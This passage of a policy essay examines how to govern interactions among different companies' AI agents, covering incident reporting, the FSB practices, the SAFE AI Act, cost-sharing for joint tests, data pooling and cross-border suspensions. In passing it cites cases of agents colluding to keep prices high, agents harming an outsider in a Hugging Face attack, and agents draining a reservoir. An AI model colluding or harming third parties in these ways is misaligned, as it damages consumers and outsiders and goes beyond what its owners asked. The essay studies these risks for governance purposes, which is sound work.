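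The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and had announced a proof of concept and a report, but no findings. Even good results would cover only part of the problem, because portfolio managers differ from bank customers whose agents move deposits, and simulated managers may differ from those that real firms have adapted with their own data and instructions. Central banks could later ask firms to enter their actual agents, as the Bank of England did with firms' plans in its system-wide exercise.

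### Public authorities: incident reports

Authorities also need to hear about failures, because a single company may see too few to notice a pattern. If a fault in how two widely used agents interact causes trouble once a year at each of 200 companies, someone who collects all the reports sees almost four a week.

NASA has run the US Aviation Safety Reporting System for the aviation regulator since 1976. The system takes reports of near misses and other safety problems, but not of accidents, which other authorities investigate. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, and NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it has learned. A similar system for AI could accept reports from deployers and platform operators, since a developer may never find out that its agent got into a dispute with another company's agent.

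California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But the law concerns catastrophic risks from individual developers' models, so it would not cover two shopping agents that keep pushing up each other's prices.

Liability can discourage companies from reporting failures. Leveson warns that a search for someone to blame discourages people from explaining what happened, and a company that reports a failure honestly may give evidence to the people suing it. As a compromise, aviation protects the report without excusing the accident. A company could likewise avoid a fine for a near miss it reported promptly, while remaining liable for any damage its agents did.

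### The rules as they stand

As of early December 2026, most of the main rules and proposals concern single companies or models.

The FSB published its 12 final practices for AI adoption on October 15. DIGIT reports that four concern governance across a whole organisation and eight concern managing AI from selection to use. The practices cover areas including data quality, explainability, human oversight and security. They are voluntary, but Skadden expects them to influence how supervisors treat banks and other firms (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

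The FSB argues in the consultation version of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that responsible adoption by firms reduces the risks to financial stability. This is true of some risks, such as a bank failing because of a bad lending model. The argument is less convincing when the risk is that many firms' models make the same reasonable choice at once. The FSB also advises stronger practices for firms that are large, complex or highly connected, and lighter ones for smaller firms and less important uses. But if 1,000 small funds run the same model, each can reasonably treat its own use as minor, although together they could move a market.

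One of the practices, managing dependence on outside AI providers, does extend beyond the firm and includes concentration in the supply chain. A bank can check whether it relies too heavily on one provider, but it cannot know how many of its competitors rely on the same one.

The White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. An audit of one company's controls could improve its tests of its own agents in groups, but would reveal little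 about how they behave with other companies' agents.

Congress has not passed any of the three main proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes one of them, the SAFE AI Act, as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

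The liability proposal most clearly fits an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where one developer's agents harmed an outsider in a way that nobody had asked for. It is harder to apply to the ten services on the booking site, since each did what its user wanted, or to the agents that drained the reservoir, since no single agent could have saved the water by taking less. A seller's agent that keeps prices high after its owner asked for good profits might also fall outside the proposal, unless a court decided that the owner's request did not include collusion.

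Work on technical standards deals with interactions more directly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The standards would be voluntary, and a protocol that lets two agents identify each other doesn't prevent them from colluding.

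| Rule or proposal | Status | What it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| FSB practices | Final, voluntary | Single financial firms, including their reliance on AI providers |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by December 31 | Single AI companies |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Single developers, with liability for harm to outsiders |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Single developers and catastrophic risks |
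| NIST's work on agents | In progress, voluntary | Interactions, through identity, security and shared protocols |

None of the five makes anyone responsible for testing how different companies' agents behave together. Competition law and market regulation cover some of the results, such as cartels and manipulation, but usually after the harm has begun.

### Who pays for work that protects everyone?

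Suppose that agents from 20 developers share a market, and a joint test costing £1 million would prevent £8 million of harm. If courts divided the damages equally, each developer would save £400,000 from the test, so none would pay for it alone. With only four developers, each would save £2 million, and any of them would gain by paying, though each would prefer that another developer paid. If nobody can prove whose agents caused the harm, the victims bear the loss and the developers save nothing by testing.

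Courts could let victims recover full damages from any developer that contributed to the harm. That would help the victims and give a large developer more reason to pay for the test. But it could make a careful company pay for a careless one that has gone bankrupt, which might discourage careful companies from joining shared markets.

A compulsory fee avoids some of this trouble. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority pays for its work mainly with fees from the firms it regulates. If agents made 100 billion transactions a year, a fee of a hundredth of a penny on each would raise £10 million a year for system-wide tests. Companies whose agents interact most would pay most, but the fee would match the risk only roughly, since one huge trade can be more dangerous than a million small purchases. Collecting the fee from platforms would be simplest, but it would give agents' owners a small reason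 to deal with each other directly and avoid the platform's safeguards.

### Who can see across firms?

The information needed to tell whether agents are acting alike is spread across different organisations. A bank knows what its own agents ordered and why. A stock exchange sees orders from every firm but may not know which model produced each one. A model's developer may see requests from hundreds of firms, but not necessarily the trades that follow. Its contracts may also forbid it to share what it sees.

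Since 2018, European Union rules have required investment firms to identify the algorithm responsible for a trading decision when they report a transaction. But each firm assigns its own codes, so a regulator could not tell from the codes that two firms had built trading agents on the same language model. Regulators could also require the name and version of the underlying model. This would be a small change to the form, but firms would have to know which model their supplier was using on the day of the trade.

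Companies can't easily pool such data themselves. Sharing details of prices and strategies could help them collude, and the RealPage case shows that authorities may object. A public body could collect the data in confidence and publish only aggregate figures, such as the share of trading that depends on each model. The body would need strong security, because a record of every firm's agents and their weaknesses would be useful to an attacker.

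It would also need patience. After the 2010 flash crash, the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered exchanges and brokers in 2012 to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of share and options trading. They were still disputing how to split the cost in 2025, when a federal appeals court struck down the funding plan.

### Who acts across borders?

A bank in Frankfurt might use a model from a company in San Francisco to trade on an exchange in London. The model might develop a fault at nine in the morning in London, when it's one in the morning in San Francisco. The British authorities can stop trading on the exchange, but they can't order the developer to repair the model or the German bank to switch it off everywhere.

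The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together authorities from many countries, so it is a natural place to share warnings and agree on common tests. But its decisions are not binding, and it can't suspend an agent. A country can act on its own by setting conditions for access to its market. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires many foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. Countries could also require foreign agents to have a local contact who can stop them at any hour. That would work for banks and large platforms, but a small company abroad might ignore it.

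Authorities would also have to coordinate their suspensions, because one country can stop its half of a deal while the other half goes ahead. This happened in June 1974, when German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt at the end of the German business day. Other banks had already paid it German marks that day but never received the dollars it owed them in New York, where it was still morning. Central banks set up the Basel Committee later that year to improve the supervision of international banks, but CLS, a system that settles both sides of a currency trade together, did not start until 2002.
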